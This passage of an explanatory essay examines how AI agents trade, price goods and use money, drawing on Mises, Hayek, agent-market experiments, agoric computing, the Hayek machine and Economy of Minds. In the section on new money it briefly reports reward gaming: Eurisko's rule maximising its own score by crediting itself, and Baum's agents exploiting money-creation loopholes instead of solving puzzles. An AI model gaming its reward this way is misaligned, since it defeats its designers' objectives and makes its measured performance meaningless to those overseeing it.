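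Suppose two agents each think that their own principal would prefer the other's book, and each has a 61 percent chance of being right. If they swap, both people are better off only 37 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.61). Both are worse off in 15 percent of cases, and one gains while the other loses in 48 percent. These figures assume that the agents' mistakes are independent and that the agents judge these two books no more accurately than they judge the average pair. An agent that traded only when it felt sure would do better. Still, the fact that both agents accept a swap may be a poor guide to whether both people would have accepted it.

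Adding more traders would not fix this. The agents' mistakes might cancel out in the price of a popular novel, but a reader whose agent confused history with historical fiction would still get the wrong book.

Project Swap cannot show whether AI agents make the more ambitious discoveries that Hayek had in mind, because Anthropic scored the agents against rankings that people could already give. Someone browsing a shelf may pick up a book on a subject they would never have mentioned in an interview, and they lose that chance if they send an agent instead. An agent can also lack simple facts that the person would remember at once. One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. His agent had judged his taste very well, but it did not know he had the snowboard, and the rules did not allow it to ask.

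### Busy streets and fixed menus

A market can allocate goods well once even if its prices don't respond when conditions change. Testing whether they respond requires observing a market for longer. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town of 100 language-model agents on the map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could change their prices and wages. Tourists arrived from outside and spent money.

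Regmi and colleagues compared towns where one tourist arrived every two hours with towns where six arrived every hour, over two simulated weeks. With twelve times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 3 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In both cases, owners changed the prices of about a dozen of the 3,981 items on the town's menus.

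These prices hardly moved, but a tin price that stayed fixed after the mine failed would be stable in the same sense. The chain of adjustments that Hayek described stopped with the business owner, so a cook or supplier who looked only at menus and pay could not have told a quiet fortnight from a busy one.

It is less clear that the agents were at fault. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design made menu prices sticky to begin with. In a typical run the agents changed a price about 18 times in some 28,000 actions, and nobody tested whether reminding owners would have made them change prices more often. Demand may also have put little pressure on prices. About 13 percent of the agents' attempts to buy things failed whether tourists were few or many, so tourists do not seem to have crowded out residents. If a restaurant can serve every customer, there is no excess demand, and tatonnement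 would leave its prices unchanged. An owner who wanted more profit might still have tried a higher price, which is the kind of alertness Kirzner had in mind, but these owners rarely did.

Extra money did not circulate much among the residents either. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 Nepalese rupees each, and almost two weeks later those agents still held 97 percent of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4 percent of the gift, and that difference could be due to chance. Human households typically spend between 20 and 50 percent of a windfall. If agents hoard money, a boom would spread slowly among them, and a seller waiting for demand to rise before raising a price could wait a long time.

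The choice of model mattered here too. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B, the model behind most of their towns, with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they measured changed, and the median agent's wealth fell by 23 percent. Both models are fairly small, so owners running on a leading model might set prices quite differently. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes, though only six pairs of runs tested this.

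Slow changes in the agents' wealth ranking are also easy to miss in short runs. After two weeks, the order from richest to poorest was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 in four runs of twelve weeks and to 0.75 in the only run of twenty-six weeks.

### One good round is not a stable price

The bicycle market shows that a market can be fairly efficient even when its price does not respond to new information. At first the price is $75, and Ada and Ben buy from Xi and Yves. Suppose the same six people return the next day with three new bicycles, but Cy's bus route has closed and he would now pay $95. The price should rise to between $80 and $90, so that Ada and Cy buy and Ben drops out. If it stays at $75, three people want the two bicycles on offer. If Ben gets one of them, the total gain is $90 instead of the possible $105, so the market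 is still 86 percent efficient.

High efficiency in one of Erdogan and colleagues' auctions therefore does not show what the same agents would do after such a change. Each auction ended after a single round, and Project Deal's agents had one week to sell things that mostly had no close substitute. An inexpensive and direct test would be to give language-model agents private price limits and let them trade in a double auction for several days, as Smith's students did. The experimenter could then raise one buyer's limit and record whether the price moves into the new range and how many rounds it takes.

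## What does money add to exchange between agents?

A and B swapped compute for data without money, and with only two agents and two goods they didn't need it. Money becomes useful when an agent has to compare plans that use many different goods, or wants something from another agent that wants nothing the first one owns. Mises cared most about comparing plans and based his 1920 argument against socialism on it.

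### Adding up unlike things

Some choices need no arithmetic. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) gives the example of a society that can decide whether it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil by consulting its wishes. A lone farmer can judge whether to graze more animals or hunt more, because the effort and the results are easy to see. Choices about goods used to make other goods are harder. Someone choosing between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine has to compare long chains of labour, steel and machinery.

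Suppose a company's AI agents can produce a market report in two ways. Data costs $1 a unit, and human review costs $20 an hour.

| Plan | Compute | Data | Checking | Cost if compute is $2 | Cost if compute is $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 units | 10 units | 2 hours | $130 | $170 |
| Second | 25 units | 30 units | 3 hours | $140 | $165 |

Neither plan uses less of every input, so we need money prices to tell which is cheaper, and the answer depends on the price of compute. If a customer will pay $150 for the report, the first plan makes a $20 profit when compute costs $2. At $3, both plans lose money because other buyers will pay more for the inputs than this customer will pay for the report.

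Mises's argument has five steps:

1. Choosing among production plans requires a common unit for costs and results.
2. People's wants cannot supply the unit, because valuations are only rankings.
3. Exchange ratios can supply it. They reflect the valuations of everyone who trades, and they convert every good into amounts of one good, money.
4. Means of production, such as steel or compute, have exchange ratios only if separate owners trade them.
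5. If the state owns all the means of production, nobody trades them. They have no prices, and planners cannot calculate.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Mises imagined a socialist state that made its iron syndicate pay its coal syndicate for coal. He held that no price could form unless each syndicate owned what it used, and that the system would then no longer be socialist. Branches of a private firm keep separate accounts, but they take their prices from the outside market. Publicly owned firms can do the same as long as private firms trade around them.

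Monetary calculation therefore requires that means of production be traded, as consumer goods are, and that the same money buy both. If AI agents sold finished work for dollars but were allotted their compute, the first condition would fail, and nobody could tell whether the work was worth the compute.

Even where both conditions hold, money measures only what people buy and sell. Someone costing a waterworks can include the tourist trade it would drive away, but not the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil. Mises thought beauty, health and honour were rational grounds for a decision that people have to weigh directly. He ridiculed attempts to put a money figure on the lives lost in a war. He also denied that money is a fixed measure, because its purchasing power changes, though usually too little to upset a calculation over a short period.

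### Fewer ratios, busier markets

Each of n goods can trade against n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 exchange ratios, counting each pair once. If one of the goods is money, n − 1 prices are enough. For 1,000 goods, that means 999 prices instead of 499,500 ratios.

Money prices determine the ratios at which other goods trade for each other. If a unit of compute costs $6 and a unit of storage costs $1, one unit of compute should trade for six of storage. At any other ratio, an agent could trade money, compute and storage in a circle and end up with more than it started with.

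A thousand goods have about half a million pairwise exchange ratios. Software can easily store that many numbers, so saving memory is a weak reason for AI agents to use money, but each ratio has to come from actual trades. If agents spread a million trades a day evenly over every pair, each pair gets about two. If they trade everything against money, each good gets about a thousand. Starr and Spini (2022) model an economy with a separate trading post for each pair of goods. Traders benefit from using a busy market, so trade can concentrate on a single medium of exchange. In some of their examples, households consume more with money than under barter if their tastes differ enough relative to the size of the economy.

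Differences in taste can strengthen the case for money, but it can also be made without them. *Graphical Exchange Mechanisms* (2015) derives a role for money from the mechanism of trade alone, whatever the agents own or want. The argument supports using one good as money, without favouring any particular good.

### Three agents in a ring

Agents could quote every price in dollars and still barter. The reason to hold money is clearer in an example from Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, with their three goods renamed here:

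| Agent | Owns | Value of a unit of compute | Value of a unit of data | Value of a unit of storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 compute, 1 data | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 data, 1 storage | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 storage, 1 compute | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 wants agent 3's compute but can offer only data, which agent 3 has no use for. The other two pairs have the same problem, so bartering in pairs achieves nothing. But if agent 1 gives its data to agent 2, agent 2 gives its storage to agent 3, and agent 3 gives its compute to agent 1, every agent's total rises from 3 to 4.

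Now suppose each agent has $2 and values a dollar at 1. Agent 1 buys agent 3's compute for $1.50, which leaves each better off by 0.5. Agent 3 then buys agent 2's storage for $1.50, and agent 2 buys agent 1's data for $1.50. Each trade on its own benefits both sides, so nobody has to notice the ring. At the end, each agent has its $2 back and has gained 1.

Feldman (1973) proved a general version in *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*. If everyone holds some of the same good and values it, and no pair of agents can gain from a trade, then no larger group can gain either, so the allocation is Pareto efficient.

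To see why, call the common good money and suppose no pair of agents can gain by trading. Anyone who owns storage must then value one more unit of it, in money, at least as highly as anyone else does. Otherwise, both would gain if the owner sold a little to the person who values it more, who has money to pay for it. So all owners of storage put the same money value on it, and nobody puts a higher one. That value is the price of storage, and every other good can be priced in the same way. At these prices nobody wants to buy or sell anything more, so the allocation is an equilibrium and, by the first welfare theorem, efficient. The argument relies on small trades, so goods must be divisible and the condition about blends that Arrow and Debreu used must hold.

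The theorem also requires that everyone still has money when trading stops. An agent that has run out of money may be unable to buy a good that a longer chain of swaps could have supplied. Goldman and Starr cite a companion result by Trout Rader in which one agent holds some of every good and can therefore act as a dealer for all the others. The economy then does not need a good that everyone holds.

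Neither result shows that prices will settle. People paid in cash in the laboratory version of Scarf's economy, and prices still circled.

### When each pair meets only once

Joseph Ostroy and Ross Starr assume that everyone already knows the equilibrium prices and ask how much information agents need to carry out the trades. They begin with a story about a scholar who pays for a $15 hotel room with his own textbook. The hotel exchanges the book for soap, the soap distributor exchanges it for detergent, and it passes through several more hands before reaching a student who needs it for a course. The hotel clerk has good reason to accept the book only if the clerk knows where it can go next.

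*Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* (Ostroy and Starr, 1974) models trade in which each pair of agents meets exactly once. Agents can't hand over goods they don't have, and both sides of every swap must have equal value. One of the paper's examples has four agents, whose goods could be apples, bread, cheese and dates, each worth $1. Agent 1 has apples and wants dates, agent 2 has bread and wants apples, agent 3 has cheese and wants bread, and agent 4 has dates and wants cheese.

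| Who meets | With barter | If each agent also has $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1 swaps apples for bread; 3 swaps cheese for dates | 2 buys apples; 4 buys cheese |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | No trade | 1 buys dates; 3 buys bread |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 1 swaps bread for dates | Nothing left to do |

Under barter, agent 1 has to accept bread it does not want. This makes sense only if it knows that agent 3 wants bread and will have dates by the time they meet. With money, each agent needs to know only what it wants and what its partner is selling.

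Ostroy and Starr proved that a coordinator who knows everyone's trades can always complete them in one round of meetings. No rule that uses only the two partners' identities, unmet wants and past trades can do this in every economy. A rule limited to this information can work if everyone starts with enough money to pay for all their planned purchases, or if one trader has a large enough stock to supply everybody else.

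Holding enough money to buy everything before selling anything is a demanding requirement. Ostroy and Starr also found that agents can do without money, large stocks or extra information if they meet for more rounds, for instance as many rounds as there are traders. Money therefore saves time and communication, which are usually scarcer for people than for software.

A complete shared record of past trades could also replace money. Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, imagines that John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul buys John's apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. The money shows George that John gave up his apples. If George could look this up, John could get the bananas without paying, provided everyone rewarded past gifts as they now reward payment.

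AI agents could keep such a record, but it would reveal more than money does. Kocherlakota notes that an insurer who saw all of someone's medical purchases might infer a hereditary illness and refuse to insure that person. Recording only a running balance of what each agent has given and received would protect privacy better, but that balance would in effect be money.

### Agents that did not invent money

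In a 2026 experiment, Rohit Krishnan and Imas tested whether language-model agents could manage without money (*Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*). Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. It succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

Barter worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of trades succeeded. A swap requires two agents who each want what the other has, which economists call the double coincidence of wants. If each agent wants the good of another agent chosen at random, the chance that the other agent wants its good in return is 1 in 7 with eight agents and 1 in 11 with twelve.

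Krishnan and Imas then added a central planner, which helped slightly. Next they let agents give each other IOUs. These could have become money if agents had accepted them in order to pass them on, but the agents did not do this, even though the models could say in conversation that it would be sensible. Finally, they introduced money and an exchange where agents posted bids and offers. The success rate rose to 100 percent, and the work needed grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

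This is good evidence that an exchange with money can clear trades that language-model agents fail to arrange by themselves. In the run with eight agents, the exchange handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages, but prices stayed fixed throughout, so the result does not show that agents can discover prices. Krishnan and Imas, like Ostroy and Starr, tested whether agents could carry out trades, not whether they could find the right terms. The last version added money and a central exchange together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

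The planner's poor result is weak evidence against planning, because an ordinary program that knew what every agent wanted could solve this problem by sending each good to whoever wanted it. Erdogan and colleagues' mediator did nearly that well on a harder problem.

Money might also need longer to emerge. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) reviews simulations in which a good can become money without anyone choosing it. One from 1990 used simple programs that revised their strategies with experience, in a three-good economy based on work by the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright. Language-model agents might also learn to pass on IOUs if they had many more rounds and could remember which ones others had accepted.

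### Why accept a token?

An agent that sells its data for a token gives up something useful for a token it may have no use for itself. It gains only if it can later exchange the token for something it values more than the data. This looks circular, since people want money for what it buys, but it can buy things only because people want it.

Mises resolved this circularity in *The Theory of Money and Credit* (1912) by bringing in time. How much money people want to hold today depends on what it bought yesterday, which depended on what it had bought the day before. The chain goes back to the day people first used the good as money, when its value still came entirely from other uses, as gold's did. Mises called this the regression theorem. It implies that people cannot turn a worthless token into money just by agreeing to value it. But a token can begin as a claim on something valuable and stay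 in use after the right to redeem it has ended.

In *Human Action*, Mises insisted that nobody could construct even a hypothetical exception to his regression theorem. Kiyotaki and Wright later described economies in which an intrinsically worthless object circulates because each trader expects others to accept it. *Scale Invariance, Bounded Rationality and Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2009) points out that such models do not explain how an economy would move from barter to that kind of money. Since Mises agreed that something can remain money after losing its other uses, his theorem is mainly a claim about how money starts. A designer could try to start a currency by instructing some agents to accept a token at a stated rate, but an agent working for somebody else would have no reason to follow that instruction.

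If money could be redeemed for compute, such an agent would have a reason to accept it. *ClawCoin* (2026) proposes a cryptocurrency linked to the cost of compute, on the grounds that existing AI-related tokens do not give agents a shared unit based on cost unless something outside the system anchors them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "tokens" in another sense, for the small pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for. It goes further, treating these tokens as an input to production, a medium of exchange and a unit of account.

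A currency tied to compute would have a use other than as money from the start, as Mises's theorem requires. Its purchasing power would also follow the price of compute. If that price halved relative to other goods, a token redeemable for a fixed amount of compute would buy half as much, and anyone who had already lent tokens would be repaid in less valuable ones.

Quoting prices in compute is also different from measuring a good's cost by the compute used to produce it. Mises's objection to counting labour hours applies to the second practice. He compared two goods that each take 10 hours of labour in total. The first takes 8 hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The second takes 9 hours of direct work and one unit of the material. Their labour totals are equal, although the first uses twice as much of a scarce material. Similarly, if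 two reports took equal processing time but different amounts of scarce data, a count of compute would not show the difference.

Money may also have value because someone outside the exchange accepts it. In the model in *Monetary General Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (Starr, 2002), an otherwise worthless token has a positive price because people can pay taxes with it, and it becomes the medium of exchange because its transaction costs are low. Similarly, the agents in Project Deal accepted dollars because the people they represented could spend them elsewhere. This is probably the simplest explanation of why money has value to agents that work for people.

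Dollars also spare a seller from judging unfamiliar goods. *A Walrasian Theory of Money and Barter* describes a banana seller who knows little about apples and suspects that the person offering them knows more. She may refuse the swap because she fears getting bad apples. An agent offered a dataset it can't inspect may refuse for the same reason. Whichever token agents use, someone has to enforce ownership of it and stop agents from creating more at will.

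### Could a computer do without markets?

Mises held that the means of production have no common unit of value without exchange, but mathematicians have since found one. Suppose a planner has 100 units of compute and 80 of data to produce two kinds of report. Report X takes 2 units of compute and 1 of data, and the planner values it at 5 points. Report Y takes 1 unit of compute and 2 of data, and the planner values it at 4 points. The best plan is to produce 40 of X and 20 of Y, which uses all the compute and data and is worth 280 points.

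One more unit of compute would raise the total to 282, and one more unit of data would raise it to 281. These increases, 2 and 1, are called shadow prices, and they exist even though nobody has owned, traded or paid for anything. The planner can use them to judge new proposals. For example, a third kind of report that needed 3 units of each input would have to be worth more than 9 points to raise the total.

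In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could find prices by trial and error (tatonnement). In 1967, he wrote that he would now solve the equations on a computer in under a second. He regarded the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device whose adjustments might never converge. He conceded that some economic problems would be too large for any computer.

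Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, extend this argument against Hayek. They argue that no planner has to hold all the facts in one mind, because firms already keep their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, and airline booking systems centralise the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay local. A computer can also test many plans without moving any goods, whereas a market has to carry out mistaken plans to discover the mistakes. They also dispute Hayek's tin example. A manufacturer needs to know whether tin has become expensive because of a strike or because the ore is running out, since it might wait out a strike but would have to redesign its products if the ore ran out. This is a good objection to the claim that people need to know only the price, though it does not show that prices are useless.

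Austrian economists reply that the problem is knowledge, not computing power. Boettke (2023) recounts in *Don Lavoie* how Lavoie, an economist who had worked as a programmer, made this case in the 1980s. He argued that much of the knowledge markets use arises only when people face particular choices, that some of it is hard to put into words, and that circumstances keep changing. Cockshott and Cottrell themselves give an example, though they draw a different lesson from it. Many people cannot list the Christmas presents they will buy until they have seen the goods and the prices.

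Boettke adds that computers do well where the rules are fixed, as in chess, but not where people must improvise. That claim is much weaker now that AI agents interview strangers and bargain in words. The point about knowledge has held up better, because a central planner in Project Swap would have needed the same knowledge of people's tastes that the agents lacked.

The planner faces a further problem if the agents have different objectives, because the 5 points and 4 points in the example come from a single ranking. If report X serves agent A's objective and report Y serves agent B's, the planner has to decide how much B's gains count relative to A's. If it valued Y at 8 points instead of 4, the shadow price of compute would fall from 2 to 0.67 and that of data would rise from 1 to 3.67. In a market, how much each agent's objective counts depends on what that agent owns. That may be no fairer,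 but nobody has to rank the agents' objectives.

The agents also have a reason to mislead the planner. If A claimed that report X was worth 9 points, the planner would produce 50 of X and none of Y. A would get ten more reports, but the true value of the plan would fall from 280 points to 250. Cockshott and Cottrell largely leave incentives aside. In a market, A would have to pay for the extra compute and data. But that discourages exaggeration only if A is spending its own money, or a fixed budget that it could use for other things. An agent whose owner always tops up its account has little reason to spend carefully.

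## Has internal exchange coordinated the parts of AI systems?

Computer programs also have little incentive to use processor time carefully if they aren't charged for it. To fix this, computer scientists in the 1980s proposed internal exchange, in which the modules of one system would own resources and charge each other for using them. Such systems have since solved hard problems, but only when their designers strictly controlled which modules owned what and where new money could come from.

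### Rent for memory and processor time

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) called such systems "agoric", after the *agora*, the marketplace of a Greek city. The traders are pieces of software called objects, which can range from a few lines of code to a large program.

Ownership begins with encapsulation, the rule that no object can read or alter the contents of another. Programmers had adopted it to prevent the bugs that often arose when one part of a program changed data that another part relied on. Encapsulation lets each object do its work without interference from others, and Miller and Drexler argued that computer science had in effect reinvented property rights.

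They wanted to extend these rights to processor time and storage. A common scheduling rule gives every running process an equal turn. If two users each run one process, each gets half the processor. But if one user starts three more, that user has four of the five processes and gets 80 percent of the processor. Users who had to buy processor time would have a reason not to do this.

Prices would also help objects choose between resources. Suppose a program needs the same result ten times an hour, and each calculation costs 2 cents. Storing the result is worthwhile as long as storage costs less than 20 cents an hour. If other programs bid the price up to 25 cents, the program should delete the result and recalculate it each time. Like the tin users in Hayek's example, it does not need to know why the price rose.

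Fixed priorities can miss such adjustments. In one of Miller and Drexler's examples, an urgent job runs slightly faster on the better of two computers, while a less urgent job runs much faster there. A scheduler that always serves urgent jobs first would give the better computer to the urgent job. With prices, the less urgent job would bid more for it, and the urgent job would take the other computer because it was cheap.

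In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out how to charge for processor time and storage. A process that loses an auction for processor time isn't running, so it can't raise its bid. They therefore proposed bids that rise automatically the longer a process waits. For storage, each object would pay rent to the owner of the memory it occupied and charge a retainer to other objects that used it. The memory's owner would delete any object that couldn't pay.

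Charging objects rent for storage solves an old problem in clearing out memory, which is how to remove objects that refer to one another in a loop but that nothing else uses. Suppose three such objects sit on three companies' computers. Each looks useful to the company that stores it because another object refers to it. If each owes $1 a day in rent and they have $30 between them, the retainers they pay each other don't add to the total. Rent takes $3 a day, so all three are bankrupt after ten days. The companies do not have to show each other what the objects contain.

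These papers offered designs and arguments, and Miller and Drexler acknowledged that nobody had yet built a full agoric system. They also expected that keeping accounts for very small objects would use more resources than it saved, so these objects would group into something like firms, which would trade with outsiders but use simpler rules internally.

### Where new money may come from

The three objects go bankrupt only because they cannot create money. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) draws this lesson from Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted of rules of thumb that created and scored other rules of thumb, and it gave more computing time to rules that scored high for "interestingness". One rule reached the maximum score just by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others found interesting.

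Lenat protected some of the scoring rules from change, but those rules could then no longer improve. Forbidding rules to reward themselves would not have been enough, because two rules could have rewarded each other. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that no rule could create, so that a group of rules could gain money only from outside the group.

John Holland's classifier systems, another design of the 1980s, came closer to a market. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes how they worked. Each classifier was a simple rule with a condition, an action and a number called its strength, which served as its money. Classifiers whose conditions matched the current situation made bids based on their strength. The highest bidders acted and paid their bids to the classifiers that had been active just before and had set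 up the situation. When an action earned a reward from outside, the active classifiers gained strength.

Holland called this method the bucket brigade, because money passes back along the chain of actions like buckets along a line of people. It addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions helped when a system acts a hundred times and gets a reward at the end. An early action can earn money if it regularly leads to situations that later classifiers will pay to act in.

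Kwee and colleagues point out that Holland's system did not conserve credit, so money could come from nothing. Suppose that whenever one module pays 10, another receives 12. Two modules could then grow rich by paying each other in turn, without doing anything useful, and outbid the modules that helped to earn rewards.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, found a second fault, in ownership. Many classifiers could be active at once, and those active when a reward arrived usually shared it. If three useful classifiers share a reward of 90, each gets 30. If a useless fourth is also active, each gets 22.5, so the useless classifier profits even if it makes the system worse.

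Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed systems in 1987 that conserved credit, except for what modules spent on computation and what they received as outside rewards. But modules in those systems could still steal from one another. A working economy seemed to need both conserved money and secure property.

### Selling the right to act

Eric Baum tried to provide both in the Hayek machine, which he named after the economist. It auctions the right to act on the whole problem, so only one agent at a time can act and collect rewards. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and then receives any reward that results, plus the next winner's bid.

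Suppose three agents answer a customer's question. A searcher finds documents, an analyst works out the answer and a writer submits it. The customer pays 100 for a correct answer. The first winning bidder pays its bid to the system because there is no previous winner to pay.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 20 to the system | 50 from the analyst | 30 |
| Analyst | 50 to the searcher | 80 from the writer | 30 |
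| Writer | 80 to the analyst | 100 from the customer | 20 |

The gains add up to 80, the customer's 100 minus the 20 that went to the system, because the payments between agents cancel out. The searcher receives nothing from the customer, but it earns money because its documents are worth 50 to the analyst. If a careless searcher found useless documents and no analyst would pay more than 5 to continue, the searcher would lose 15, and it would go bankrupt if it kept doing this.

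Competition drives the bids up. A second writer could bid 90 and still gain 10 from the customer's payment. The analyst would then receive 90 instead of 80, so a rival analyst could afford to bid more than 50, and the searcher would receive more. If the bids reached 97, 98 and 99, each agent would gain only 1.

The sales are voluntary because an agent that owns the right to act can keep it by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing since it pays itself. In the version that Baum built with Igor Durdanovic, successful agents also created slightly altered copies of themselves, gave each copy some starting money and took a share of its profits. The system removed agents that lost money and charged a small tax on computation.

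Baum (1996) argues in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent, that the auction selects the agent with the highest estimate, and that a new agent can establish itself only if it is worth more than its direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic tested their version on a puzzle in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The only reward came when the copy was complete. Their best run solved almost 90 percent of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while the other learning methods they tried could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. No one assigned roles to the thousand or so agents, but most of them added blocks to the copy, a few others cleared away wrong blocks, and some declared the puzzle finished.

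The agents had help from a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the economy solved puzzles of about 50 blocks, still several times more than the other methods managed with it. Baum and Durdanovic acknowledged that people can easily write a program that solves such puzzles, so the result matters today mainly for what it showed about the rules of exchange.

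They also broke those rules on purpose. When they let agents create money in various ways, the agents exploited each method instead of solving the puzzles. When money drained out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In another test, they chose each winner by lottery, with odds proportional to the bids. An owner that bid 80 against a rival's 20 would lose the right to act one time in five, despite bidding more. The economy then never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. In this system, at least, secure ownership and conservation of money were necessary.

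### A price that settled at 100

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine and tried it in a small maze. The system started at one end or the other and had to reach food in the middle. Two squares along the way looked the same but required opposite moves, so the system had to record where it had started. It had one bit of memory, and each agent could either make one move or change that bit.

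After about 1,000 attempts the economy had solved the maze. It had at times held more than 1,000 agents, but only eight remained. Every bid had converged to 100, the reward for reaching the food, as competition should produce in the example with the searcher, the analyst and the writer. Profits had disappeared, as in Mises's evenly rotating economy. The surviving agents' wealth still ranged from about 104 to 951, because some had earned more than others before bids reached 100.

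These prices had an even firmer anchor than the price of Lachmann's potatoes, because the researchers paid 100 every time and the maze never changed.

The economy was unstable on larger problems. Kwee and colleagues found the system hard to reproduce, and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". They first gave it five hand-built agents that could solve the block puzzle together, and it copied stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. Progress was much slower when they let agents create children. A new agent always outbid the existing ones on its first try, which probably interrupted chains of actions that had been working. When the economy had to find its own agents, it copied stacks of at most five blocks.

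Their version differed from the original in several ways, such as giving each agent only one rule, so it did not exactly test Baum and Durdanovic's claims. But it exposed a problem that any such economy faces. New agents have to get a turn before anyone can find out whether they are better, and every turn they get could disrupt an arrangement that already works.

### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the same rules to much more capable traders, agents made from language models. Every agent runs on the same language model but has its own instructions, wealth and bid. One part of the instructions defines when the agent is eligible to act, and the other defines what it should do.

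At each step, the eligible agent with the highest bid wins and acts. Its payment follows the Hayek machine's rule:

winner's new wealth = old wealth − bid + any reward

previous winner's new wealth = old wealth + bid

An agent never changes its bid. When a new agent first becomes eligible, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so it wins and gets at least one trial. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving all agents the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth. Fixed bids worked best. They connect this result with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

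Every agent periodically pays rent between tasks, so an agent that never does anything useful eventually runs out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents in two ways. It copies the instructions of the richest agents with small changes, and it rewrites the instructions of failed agents to correct what went wrong.

Prices can still adjust under these rules, because agents that bid badly disappear. Suppose acting at some point is worth 60, counting both the reward and the next winner's bid. An agent that bids 40 gains 20 each time. If each new agent is a copy that bids 1 more than the current highest bidder, copies enter at 41, 42 and so on, and each takes over from the last. A copy that bids 61 loses 1 each time and eventually goes bankrupt. The highest surviving bid ends up between 59 and 60.

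Qi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the best eligible agent can earn V on average and a new agent's bid exceeds the old maximum by at most ε, the highest bid that survives in the long run lies between V − ε and V. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that new agents close to the best possible have some chance of appearing whenever bids are too low, and that average earnings do not change over time. The last assumption is hard to satisfy because an agent's earnings include the next winner's bid, so prices at one step can settle only after prices at later steps have settled.

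The training procedure also protects the economy from bad newcomers. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores every other agent's wealth to what it was before the task, and reruns the task. Traders with separate owners could hardly expect anyone to cancel their losses.

### How much did the economy add?

In the mathematics test, the economy started with agents that planned, carried out or checked one step of a solution. Each could write only a short passage at a time, and they ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Qi and colleagues chose because it was weak. Training on 100 problems raised the economy's accuracy from 15.9 to 57.0 percent. A single agent on the same model, without these restrictions, scored 51.9 percent.

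However, the 57.0 percent score came from the best run. The average across runs was 43.9 percent, so a typical economy improved a great deal but did worse than the single agent. Choosing the best run by its test score also tends to exaggerate how well that run would do on new problems.

| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9, single agent |
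| Financial research (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0, single agent |
| Scientific research (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 mean and 5.0 best, self-improving agents |
| Data transfer (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, program that evolves code |

The economy's average beat the comparison in the other three tasks. The financial test had only 20 questions, so the average advantage of 7.5 percentage points is one and a half questions. In a fifth task, designing how a computer chip should carry out calculations, the economy scored 39.3 on a measure of energy and delay, where lower is better, and a single agent on the same model scored 43.1.

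To find out which rules mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time in the financial task.

| Version | Mean (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No new agents based on failed ones | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auctions lowered performance by 4.5 percentage points on average, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by 19 or more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from replacing and rewriting agents, and much less from letting the highest bidder act. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because an agent's wealth, which depends on what other agents pay, helps determine whether the system copies it.

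The size of rents and rewards mattered too. The economy still worked when they were changed, but less accurately, so someone had to tune them. In the mathematics task, multiplying the rent by ten lowered average accuracy from 43.9 to 41.8 percent. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0 percent, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9 percent. The best run under any of these changed settings scored 47 percent, ten points below the best run under the original settings.

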